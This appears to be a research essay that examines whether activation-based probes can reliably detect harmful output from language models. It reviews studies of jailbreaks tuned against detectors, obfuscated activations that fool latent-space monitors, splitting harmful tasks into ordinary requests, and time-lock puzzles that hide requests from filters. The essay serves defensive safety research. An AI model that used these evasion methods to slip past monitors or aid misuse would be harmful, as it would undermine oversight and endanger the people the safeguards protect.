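The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-14B after each removal. The researchers removed refusal in two ways, one of which affects about 2,600 times as many weights as the other.

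| Weights removed | Harmful answers (0–1) | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmful | Quality of explanations (1–5) | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 99% | 0% | 5.0 | 100% |
| Harmful answers | 0.00 | 90% | 8% | 3.9 | 100% |
| Yes/no judgment | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 4.5 | 81% |
| Explanation | 0.51 | 99% | 0% | 3.7 | 98% |
| Refusal, few weights | 0.78 | 63% | 0% | 3.7 | 4% |
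| Refusal, many weights | 0.64 | 18% | 12% | 2.4 | 19% |

The scores for harmful answers in the first four rows come from prefilled answers, because these versions of the model refused most plain requests. So these scores aren't directly comparable with those in the last two rows.

The second row shows that the model could lose its ability to write harmful answers and still recognise harmful requests fairly well. This is consistent with the necessity claim, which doesn't say that recognition requires the ability to write harmful text.

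The third row is the reverse test. With its yes/no weights removed, the model classified no requests as harmful. But it still refused 81% of harmful requests and gave good explanations of why requests were harmful, so it can't have lost all recognition of harm. The removal may mainly have made it unable to answer "yes". Its average accuracy on a group of general reasoning tests, which includes yes/no questions, also fell from 66% to 51%.

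The effect on harmful answers is just as unclear. Orgad and colleagues describe the model's other abilities as largely intact, but its score for harmful answers fell from 0.17 to 0.07. Changes are hard to measure when the starting score is so low. Repeating the test with refusal disabled would be more informative, because the model then writes far more harmful material.

The reverse test was not possible on Llama, because removing more of its yes/no weights made its accuracy on trivia questions and the coherence of its text collapse at the same time. Llama's ability to judge harm seems to depend on weights that it also needs for ordinary language.

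The last row comes closest to a counterexample. This version of Qwen readily wrote harmful answers, yet it labelled only 18% of harmful requests as harmful, compared with 12% of harmless ones. Its explanations were fluent but wrong. For example, it labelled a request about pirating software as harmful and gave as the reason that the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

A yes/no answer is a crude measure of recognition, though. The model may still have given "yes" a higher probability for harmful requests than for harmless ones, but not high enough to answer "yes". When the researchers removed many refusal weights from Llama, it made the opposite mistake, calling 99% of harmful requests harmful but also 63% of harmless ones. We would expect such opposite errors if the removal changed how readily each model says "yes". Comparing the probability of "yes" across harmful and harmless requests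 would show how much recognition remained.

Orgad and colleagues did not probe the activations of any of these models. The version of Qwen in the last row would be a good subject for the matched-answer test of premise 2. If a flexible probe applied while the model was writing could not separate its harmful answers from harmless ones on the same subject, that would be strong evidence against the necessity claim. If the probe could separate them, the model's false statements about harm would matter much less.

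### Why separate weights don't imply absent activations

It's tempting to conclude that if recognising harm and writing harmful answers depend on different weights, a model can write without recognising. But two sets of weights can use the same activation. Suppose an activation contains a content number of 3 and a harm number of 1. When someone asks the model whether a text is harmful, it scores the answer "yes" as 4 × harm. When it writes, it scores a candidate next word as

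2 × content + 3 × harm = 9

Setting the weight of 4 to zero stops the model from outputting "yes", but the next word still scores 9 and a probe still measures a harm number of 1. Setting the weight of 3 to zero lowers the word's score to 6, but the model still outputs "yes". The two abilities depend on different weights but share one representation of harm.

The method is also likely to miss the weights that compute the harm number, because it spares weights that matter for ordinary text, and recognising that a text describes poisoning someone probably relies on ordinary understanding of language. Llama's collapse fits this explanation. If it's right, it might be hard for a model to understand what it is writing without recognising the harm, whether or not it uses that recognition.

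*How Alignment Routes*, a study of refusal, describes four models whose activations could be used to predict whether a question was politically sensitive in China, with 94% to 99% accuracy on held-out subjects. Although this information was present in all four, one model mostly answered with propaganda and another mostly with accurate information. The study also found, in three other experiments, that an attention head in the middle layers helps to start a refusal and that later heads strengthen it. Disabling only the first head in Phi-4-mini left 32 of 33 refusals, while disabling ten heads across several layers left 8. This fits earlier evidence that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate.

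### The effect of safety training

The separation between harmful answers and other abilities is much weaker in most models without safety training. Orgad and colleagues measured it by how far they could reduce harmful answers without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on trivia questions. With a limit of five percentage points and prefilled answers, they cut harmfulness by 92.2% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but by 47.5% in the pretrained version, which had only been trained to predict text.

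OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish intermediate versions, shows how the separation develops. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten points.

| Stage of training | Answer prefilled | Answer prefilled and refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| After training on long texts | 77.6% | – |
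| After training on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After training on preferred answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

When developers had trained the model only on example answers, removing the weights worked mainly by making it refuse. Once they had also trained it to prefer some answers over others, the removal worked even with refusal disabled. The researchers caution that they can't separate the effect of safety training from the effect of more training in general. Mistral-7B provides some evidence that the content of the training matters. Its chat version had no explicit safety training, and with refusal disabled the reduction was only 39.7%.

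The pretrained Qwen models are exceptions, with reductions above 93% even at the stricter limit of five points. Orgad and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included refusals, because a keyword search found refusals or warnings in 40% to 48% of the models' answers. This may be right, but the same search found refusals or warnings in 33% of answers from the earliest OLMo model, which showed much less separation.

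The pretrained Llama model wrote harmful answers that scored 0.66 on average, so a model can produce such text without a clearly separate set of weights for it. The study didn't measure whether the pretrained model recognised the harm. But if safety training shapes how models organise harmful answers, it may also shape how they represent harm while writing. Harmful output could then require a readable internal representation of harm in many chat models, but not in text generation in general.

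A researcher could find out by running the matched-answer test on a pretrained model and its chat version. If a flexible probe could find harm recognition in the chat version but not in the pretrained one, that would mean chat training produces the recognition and a model can write harmful text without it. A company could still use the probe on its chat model, but would need to retest it after each round of training.

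Further training can also undo the separation. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights used for harmful answers, then fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful examples, which largely restored their harmfulness scores. The removed weights were therefore necessary only before this further training, and most of the underlying knowledge had survived. The recovery was less complete than the scores suggest, because some restored answers were formatted as instructions but had no usable details. A second automatic judge, which rated how useful each answer would be to an attacker, rated these models lower than models that had kept all their weights.

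### Tracing the difference between harmful and harmless prompts

Another way to find out which parts of a model are involved in harmful answers is to replace activations instead of removing weights. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. They ran the model on the harmful prompt, replaced the activations in one part of it with those from the harmless prompt, and computed

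effect = distance before replacement − distance after replacement

The distance measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from those for the harmless prompt. It is the sum of the absolute differences over every token in the vocabulary. If replacing a layer's activations reduces the distance from 1.2 to 0.9, that layer's effect is 0.3.

In six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. The late effects came mostly from components that process one token at a time rather than from attention. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early layers detect whether a prompt is harmful, and late layers produce the harmful content and a signal that the last layer uses to determine whether the model complies or refuses.

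The method can't support all of this. Changing "bomb" to "book" changes the subject as well as the harm, so a layer could have a large effect because it represents the subject. In the one pair examined closely, replacing a late layer's activations changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", which is hard to interpret as a change from refusal to compliance. The data also include closer pairs, such as a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities and a request for a script to identify them. Separate results for such pairs would be better evidence about harm.

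The pattern across layers is also puzzling. Later layers compute everything from the activations they receive, so if the researchers had replaced a layer's output at every token, the rest of the model would have behaved exactly as it did on the harmless prompt. The effect would then have been as large as possible at every layer. A negative effect in the last layer suggests that the replacement was incomplete or that the tokens of the two prompts didn't line up.

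Orgad and colleagues found a different pattern across layers. Removing refusal weights from five to seven neighbouring layers was enough to disable refusal. Removing harmful-answer weights from either half of a model had less effect than removing them everywhere. In Llama, the smallest range that matched the full effect was layers 2 to 17 of 32, mostly in the first half of the model. The two studies use different models and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither identifies a single place where models produce harmful text.

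### Text that one model can read and another cannot

Researchers can use encoded text to separate what a model understands from the wording it reads. If two versions of a model receive the same encoded text and only one can decode it, a difference in their probe scores can't come from the wording.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports that its probe had an AUROC of about 0.60 on encoded text with a version of Llama-3.1 that couldn't read it. After fine-tuning taught the model to decode the text, the AUROC rose as high as 0.9885 without retraining the probe. The information the probe needed appeared when the model learned to understand the text, in a form the probe could already use.

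This is good evidence for premise 1 and some evidence for premise 3. It's weaker evidence for premise 2, because the probe may be responding only to dangerous subjects. The experiment also tests only text that the model reads, so it shows what a probe can detect when the model understands a text, but not what the model must represent to write one.

Other results suggest that the signal doesn't always take the same form. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found that probes trained only on plain text had limited success with unfamiliar encodings. Adding one family of encodings to the training data helped significantly, and adding more helped further, so the information was often present but not fully readable by a plain-text probe. The study also found that several directions, rather than one, identify harmful content. Something similar could explain the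 weak signal that Chua and colleagues found in answers to code attacks.

*How Alignment Routes* uses encoded text to study when information reaches a model's refusal mechanism. Encoding reduced the sensitivity signal by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma-2-2B. In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose above its level for harmless prompts only in layers after the head that helps start a refusal. When the researcher copied that head's activation from the plain version of each prompt into the encoded version, an automatic check counted 58 refusals in 120 attempts, up from none. The same kind of change produced no refusals in Qwen.

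Phi-4-mini may have understood the text too late to refuse. The late signal could also come from processing encoded text, and the study doesn't establish which explanation is right. If the first is right, a probe on late layers could detect harm that doesn't trigger the refusal mechanism. But the models mostly tried to decode the text or solve it as a puzzle, so these aren't cases of a model writing a harmful answer without recognising the harm.

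## Natural and optimised jailbreaks

In most of the detection studies, the attackers had no access to the detector. An attacker who can see when a detector fires can discard the jailbreaks it catches and keep the rest. A supporter of the necessity claim might therefore say that the claim is useful in practice only for "natural" jailbreaks, though only one of the word's two meanings matters to the argument.

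### Fluent wording and detector feedback

Calling a jailbreak "natural" can mean that it reads like something an ordinary user would write, or that nobody used the detector to find it. Tehabsim and colleagues study jailbreaks that are natural in the second sense. Their attacker submits published jailbreaks without seeing the detector or tuning anything against it. The table shows how the two properties combine.

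| Wording | Feedback from the detector | Example | Does the argument predict that the detector will catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | No | An ordinary question that happens to get past safety training | Yes |
| Garbled | No | A suffix that an optimiser tuned only to make the model comply | Yes |
| Fluent | Yes | A role-play prompt that the attacker kept because the detector missed it | Not reliably |
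| Garbled | Yes | A suffix that an optimiser tuned to lower the detector's score | Not reliably |

The prediction depends on whether the attacker had feedback from the detector, not on how the jailbreak is worded. The argument is based on what a model must represent to write harmful text, so a polite question and a garbled suffix that elicit the same recipe should both leave a trace. Feedback matters because a developer also needs a detector that finds the trace, and developers usually train and test detectors on jailbreaks that nobody selected for low detector scores.

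From here on, a natural jailbreak is one that someone found without feedback from the detector in question, however it is worded. An optimised jailbreak is one that someone selected or tuned using that feedback. A garbled suffix from an optimiser is therefore natural with respect to any probe whose feedback the optimiser didn't use.

### Ordinary questions that get past safety training

Fluent wording does matter for other safeguards. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) had language models write about 1,000 questions related to each of 100 harmful requests, without asking for jailbreaks or using feedback from the models they were testing. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one of the questions for 82% of the requests, and GPT-3.5 did so for 93%. With simple paraphrases of the requests, the figures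 were 41% for GPT-4 and 66% for GPT-3.5.

Any single question was unlikely to work, but on GPT-4o, 89% of requests had at least one question that drew a harmful answer. The average was about 36 such questions per request. Safety training can therefore stop nearly all rewordings of a request and still fail against someone who tries many of them.

These questions also mostly still worked against defences that look for strange wording, or that assume a jailbreak will fail if a few words or characters change. On GPT-3.5, three such defences cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 47% to between 0% and 15%, but the success rate of the ordinary questions fell only from 95% to between 82% and 88%.

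The models date from 2023 and 2024, and some of the related questions may have asked for something milder than the original request. Addepalli and colleagues also tested safety training and text-based defences, not detectors that read activations. An output-stage probe might have caught many of the harmful answers. Running such a probe on these answers would test the argument well, because the prompts have no jailbreak format that it could detect instead of harm.

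### What selection does to a correlation

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 jailbreaks that all work, and a probe's scores on them follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, the probe misses about 23 of them, so its recall on the full set is 97.7%. If the attacker finds out which 23 it misses and uses only those, the probe's recall falls to zero, even though neither the model nor the probe has changed.

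Tuning goes further than selection because the attacker can also search for low-scoring jailbreaks outside the original 1,000. A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B computes a single score from 4,096 activation values. Keeping that score below the threshold leaves 4,095 other directions in which the activations can vary, and the information the model needs to write the answer may lie mostly in those directions. The attacker may still fail, because prompts can produce only some of the possible activations, and many of those won't lead to a harmful answer. But we can't tell from high recall on natural jailbreaks whether a harmful answer with a low score is possible.

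Whether an attacker can get harmful output past a probe depends partly on whether harm recognition is a cause of the output or a by-product. Suppose an attack reduces the harm number to zero in the earlier examples with a content number and a harm number. If recognition is a by-product, the next word's score stays the same and the attack evades the probe. If recognition is a cause, the score falls and the model is less likely to write the word. Optimised jailbreaks are therefore a harder test of the necessity claim than natural ones. If a model can't write harmful text unless the number the probe reads is high, no amount of tuning will get a harmful answer past the probe.

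Attackers can also find prompts that evade a detector without ever using it. Every successful jailbreak has overcome the model's tendency to refuse, and Mishra and colleagues' decomposition showed that a detector's score may depend partly on that tendency. If it does, attackers who search for prompts that the model accepts will also tend to find prompts with low scores. A natural jailbreak may then be almost as hard to detect as an optimised one.

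### Prompt-stage detectors under attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested a prompt-stage probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training. The probe missed all 300 prompts tuned against it. The table compares the share of prompts this probe blocked with the share blocked by the same kind of probe on Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more readily.

| Prompts | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
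|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 89% | 94% |
| The same requests with a ready-made suffix | 22% | 93% |
| Fluent prompts tuned against the probe | 0% | 49% |

Lowering the threshold enough to catch the tuned prompts on Vicuna would have blocked more harmless prompts too. The threshold was −5.2, and the highest score among the 300 tuned prompts was −10.5. The researchers had set the threshold to block 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it already blocked 26% of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones.

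Other results from the same study suggest that the attacker hardly needed feedback to get past the probe. The researchers also ran the Vicuna probe on 700 prompts from searches that targeted other safeguards or none, and it blocked only 30. These prompts were natural with respect to the probe, as was the ready-made suffix, which cut the share of blocked prompts from 89% to 22%.

One possible explanation is the indirect selection described above, since all the searches tried to make the model comply. Another is that the probe had learned to recognise plain requests and failed on an unfamiliar format. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

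Feedback may have mattered more on Llama-2, where the probe blocked about two-thirds of the prompts from the other searches and about half of those from the search against the probe. But many of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. When the search against the probe found a prompt that evaded it, the probe by definition didn't block that prompt. The remaining prompts came from requests for which that search found no evading prompt.

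An early-layer probe on Vicuna blocked 21 of the 100 plain requests and none of the 300 tuned prompts. Because the probe mostly tracked topic, its failure is weak evidence about whether the model recognised harm.

Attacks that use feedback don't always defeat a detector. A separate 8-billion-parameter text classifier that checks both prompts and answers cut attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests, succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier, even though it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. A detector's resistance to one optimised attack is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another.

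### A detector that follows a prompt through the layers

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests feedback more cleanly, because it reports results for the same basic attack with and without tuning against each detector. It also introduces MTK, the detector whose thresholds and reference examples Tehabsim and colleagues varied.

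At each layer, MTK compares a prompt's activation with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts and ranks all 1,600 from nearest to farthest. It then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. This gives one number per layer, which is higher when more harmful prompts are closer than those ten. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of these numbers. According to Zhang and colleagues, jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers.

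The table shows the share of suffix attacks on Llama-2-7B that MTK and four other detectors caught, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. Of those four, HiddenDetect, HSF and SaP use activations, and GradSafe uses gradients.

| Detector | Suffixes not tuned against it | Suffixes tuned against it |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% |
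| SaP | 73% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% |

On Vicuna-7B, MTK caught 85% of the tuned attacks and the other four detectors caught none. For HiddenDetect and SaP in particular, good performance on natural jailbreaks was almost no help in predicting performance on optimised ones. MTK's results suggest that combining information from many layers can make a detector harder to evade.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of the tuned attacks on Llama-2 both succeeded and escaped MTK. They multiplied the attack success rate (72%) by the share of attacks that MTK missed (24%), which is correct only if success and detection are independent. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

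MTK caught only 29% of attempts by the most evasive version of the attack, but that version's success rate fell to 21%. The attacker therefore seems to have given up some success to evade detection. The attacks could only approximate MTK's score, though, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may break MTK.

MTK may also be detecting the suffixes rather than the harm. As a control, Mitra proposes measuring how often the detector also stops harmless requests in the same format, which would help to settle this.

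Another problem is that MTK misses more attacks when fewer false positives are allowed. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 74% of suffix attacks that nobody had tuned against it, but at 0.1% it caught only 19%.

### Detectors that read the answer

All of these activation-based detectors read the prompt, and the argument does not imply that harm can be reliably detected there. The best evidence on detecting harm in the answer comes from *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024). Its better probes, which had seen no jailbreaks in training, caught over 90% of attempts for the median type of natural jailbreak at a 1% false positive rate, and probes that read the answer worked best. But the paper also shows that a model can produce harmful output while a monitor classifies its activations as harmless. When the model had to write database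 queries, a harder task, obfuscating its activations made the queries less accurate.

The result for natural jailbreaks is good evidence that a detector can transfer to unfamiliar attacks. However, the harmless examples didn't use jailbreak formats, so the probes may have responded partly to format. The result for optimised jailbreaks contradicts the strong reading of the argument, at least for the monitors in the study. On that reading, one fixed detector fires on every harmful output. The result doesn't refute the necessity claim, because the model may still have represented the harm in a form that the monitors didn't detect.

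The loss of accuracy on the harder task, writing a database query, suggests that the activations a monitor reads sometimes help the model perform the task. If the same is true of harmful tasks that require skill, evading a detector could make the answers less useful. Writing a database query isn't harmful, so the evidence for this is only suggestive.

### Jailbreaks in circulation

Researchers know whether an attacker had feedback in an experiment, but this is less clear in deployment. When a chatbot stops in the middle of an answer, the user learns that something triggered a safeguard and can reword the request. Users also share the prompts that work and forget the ones that don't. The jailbreaks in circulation are therefore mostly those that got past the detector, even if nobody who wrote them knew it existed.

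Suppose a detector catches each variant of a jailbreak 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 variants gets past it is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

or 92%. With a detector that catches 99% of variants, the chance is still 39%.

Real attempts are not independent, because a detector that catches one variant will probably catch others like it. A variant that gets past the detector can also fail, since the model may refuse or give a useless answer. If one in ten of the variants that get through gets a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls to about 22%.

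When users share successful jailbreaks, the detector's catch rate falls. Suppose it catches 48 of the 50 variants, and other users then send each of the two it missed another 100 times. It has now caught 48 of 250 attempts, or 19%, although it still catches the same 48 variants.

The distinction between natural and optimised jailbreaks also affects how long a test result stays valid. Published jailbreaks are natural with respect to a new detector because they circulated before it existed. A year after the detector's release, the jailbreaks in circulation will include many that evade it. A developer who repeats the original test with the old collection may measure the same recall even though the detector now misses most current attacks.

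### Raising the cost of an attack

A detector can be useful even if a determined attacker can eventually get past it. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and cite arguments that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. Google deployed its probes anyway. If a detector misses 5% of independent attempts, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one through. If it misses 0.5%, the attacker needs 200. If the company closes an account after three flagged attempts, an attacker facing the 5% detector has only a 14% chance of getting a prompt through with each account, and so needs about seven accounts on average.

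Cunningham and colleagues measured this by paying people to attack successive versions of Anthropic's safeguards. In the table, as before, a weakness counts as serious if it yielded detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
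| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last system looks the strongest, but finding one serious weakness is too little evidence to be confident of that. If it were as weak as the first system, there would still be about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. The tests also differed in the models protected, the payments and the target questions.

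Attacks on the later systems were also harder to find. Four attacks got the first system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. The only attack that did this on the second system took 100 hours. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the last system without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

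More skilled attackers may need less time. No participant in the payment programme found a jailbreak that fully defeated the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Attackers may also have to accept worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks that worked against the first system affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The size of the gap worries them because it suggests that attackers could find new methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

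Most of this effort falls on the person who discovers a jailbreak. Once that person publishes it, others can use it without repeating the search. The detector's remaining protection then depends on how quickly the developer finds the published jailbreak and retrains the detector to catch it.

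## Harm that lies outside the text of any one answer

A careful reader could recognise most of the answers discussed so far as harmful, at least if they could also see the prompt. Other answers do harm only because of who receives them, what that person already has, or what they combine the answer with. A model can represent the content of such an answer perfectly without representing any harm, because the harm is not in the content.

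Sometimes the missing fact is about the user. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), two pieces of advice from a language model scored 5 out of 7 for safety for a generic user, but only 2 to 3 for the particular person who would receive them. If nothing in the conversation describes that person, the model's activations can't contain the facts that make the advice dangerous.

### A task split into ordinary answers

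Suppose a harmful task requires three pieces of information, A, B and C, each ordinary on its own. An attacker asks for each one in a new conversation. A student asks for A in the same words and gets the same answer. Apart from rounding errors, the model computes the same activations for both people's requests for A.

If three numbers in the activations record how far the answer covers A, B and C, both users' answers give (1, 0, 0). A detector that scores answers from these activations must give both the same score, whatever its weights. At any threshold it flags both or neither, so its AUROC for telling attackers from students is 0.5. If 10,000 ordinary users and ten attackers ask for A, the detector can catch the attackers only by flagging all 10,010 people.

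Premise 1 holds here because the model represents the content of A, but Premise 2 fails because the activations can't contain recognition of harm when the two texts and their contexts are identical. Reading more layers, using a more flexible probe or adding training data can't help, because the activations don't contain the difference between the two users.

This refutes the necessity claim if A counts as harmful output when an attacker receives it. If it doesn't count, the claim could still be true, but a detector based on it will miss this kind of misuse.

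If the attacker instead asks for all three parts in one conversation, the model can attend to A and B when it writes C, so it may recognise how the parts fit together. But it can also write C without working this out.

*SEAM* (2026) builds a test for AI agents that operate a computer around this kind of case. It requires

harm(I) = false, and harm(oᵢ) = false for every i

harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true

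where I is the user's instruction and each o is something the agent sees on a screen. For instance, one page might mention a person's allergy, another might list a product's ingredients, and a third might show that the product is for that person. Each task has a harmless twin in which one fact about the product is different. In a further version, one sentence states the harm outright and every page stays the same.

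These versions would make a good test for a probe. If the probe fired on the harmful task but not on its harmless twin, the model had probably combined the facts. If it fired only when a sentence stated the harm, the model may have represented each fact without inferring the harm from them.

### Matched requests in The Entanglement Wall

Many requests fall between the split task and a plain request for a weapon: their topic is dangerous, but a few words about the purpose determine whether helping would be harmful. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether probes can use those words. The study has 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one request might ask for help adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use, and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Language models drafted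 the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

For each of five models, Schwarz computed a difference-of-means direction from 100 harmful requests in AdvBench and 100 harmless ones in Alpaca. The probe took the highest value of each activation dimension across the prompt's tokens. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests, then left the probe and threshold unchanged. The table shows results on the main set of 70 pairs. The broad test compares AdvBench with the harmless questions in XSTest.

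| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched requests | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
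| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The same thresholds flagged at most 3 of the 250 XSTest questions, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have thought the false positive rate was very low.

A probe can rank most pairs correctly and still be a poor filter. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests in one pair score 5 and 4, and those in another score 3 and 2. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 3 also flags the harmless one at 4. Scores in the study similarly depended on the topic. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate on the other pairs was between 23% and 33%.

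Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests, made the opposite mistake. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Schwarz concludes that such probes can rank risk but can't be relied on to judge context. Before the main test, Schwarz set criteria for an "entanglement wall", including a large loss of AUROC and errors that persisted after recalibration. Three of the five probes met all the criteria, but the evidence for the two Qwen models was mixed.

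The conclusion is right about these probes, but the activations held more information than the probes used. Schwarz tested this on three of the models, where classifiers trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. Better training data therefore fixes much of the problem, as it did for several of the prompt-stage detectors discussed earlier.

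This success isn't strong evidence of harm recognition either. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 0.955 after the same training, and Schwarz found no sign that activations improved on the predictions of text-only classifiers. The pairs may also be less closely matched than intended. An automated judge's labels matched 94.2% of the originals, but it rated the two requests as having the same form in only 72.1% of pairs.

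Schwarz also tried a detector on the opening of the answer (at most about 20 tokens) on three models. Its AUROC on the main set of pairs was 0.88 to 0.95, higher than the prompt probes' on the same models. But it used different reference data, so the improvement may not come from reading the answer. With a fixed threshold of zero, it flagged 46% to 74% of the harmless matched requests and 63% to 70% of XSTest.

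All these pairs state their purpose in the text, so even a perfect result would leave the split task unsolved. Schwarz writes the correct label as

H = h(T, I, C)

where T is the text, I is the user's intent and C is the context, such as whether the user has permission. A probe can use only what T reveals about I and C. If two people send the same request to analyse a malicious program and only one has permission, no amount of matched training data will separate them.

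### Glukhov and colleagues on censoring by meaning

Two theoretical papers argue that some filters must fail, whatever their training data. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that block text for its meaning rather than for particular words. They give three arguments, some of which apply more than others to a detector that reads activations.

One argument applies Rice's theorem to computer programs. The theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permissible, unless all behaviours are permissible or none are. A model with a probe attached is an algorithm, so the theorem covers it. But the theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also rules out only a detector that is right about every program, so one that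 is right about most programs could still be useful.

Their argument about encoded text does apply to outputs of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible code that the user specifies.
- A harmful text remains harmful in code if the user can decode it.
- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the user has.

Suppose a filter permits text P and forbids text F. The user and the model might share a code in which P stands for F. If they do, P is harmful, so the filter must also forbid P if it is never to let harmful text through. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

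This proof doesn't apply to an output-stage detector that reads activations. Those activations can carry information about the code from the prompt, and the model would normally have to work out F to write P. Glukhov and colleagues did not consider methods based on internal representations, though they expect that guaranteeing the reliability of such methods would be hard. The limited success of plain-text probes on unfamiliar encodings suggests that this caution is justified.

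Their remaining argument is about combining permitted answers. They write a harmful text as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permissible part and S is the structure that joins them. A user who gets each part in a separate conversation can assemble w, and the filter never sees the other parts or S. The activations in each conversation don't contain them either, so this argument fully applies to a probe.

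Requesting a forbidden text in parts assumes that the user knows the text and which parts to ask for, which can be a lot to assume. Anyone can get single letters from a chatbot, but arranging them into a forbidden text requires already knowing it. Splitting a task is dangerous only when the parts contain something the attacker lacks and the attacker can put them together.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a worst case in which the model works out a forbidden text in every conversation but reveals only a tiny piece of it each time. An output filter would find nothing harmful in any one answer. A probe that reads the model's activations might detect the harm, because the model has to process the harmful content each time. Detection by a probe therefore depends on whether the model processes the harmful whole or only an ordinary part of it.

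### Ball and colleagues on filters outside the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that can't see inside the model and have limited computing time. Its main theorem is about filters on prompts and assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but others can solve it only through a long series of steps.

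Their example starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The result is

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two primes. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, a solver has to do ten squarings, which lead to 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With a very large t and primes too large for anyone to find from n, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

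A time-lock puzzle can hide a harmful request in a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and carries out the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are an attacker and a model for which every such filter fails. They built the model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They also prove versions for more powerful filters, in which the attacker and the model share a secret key or the attacker uses the model's public key.

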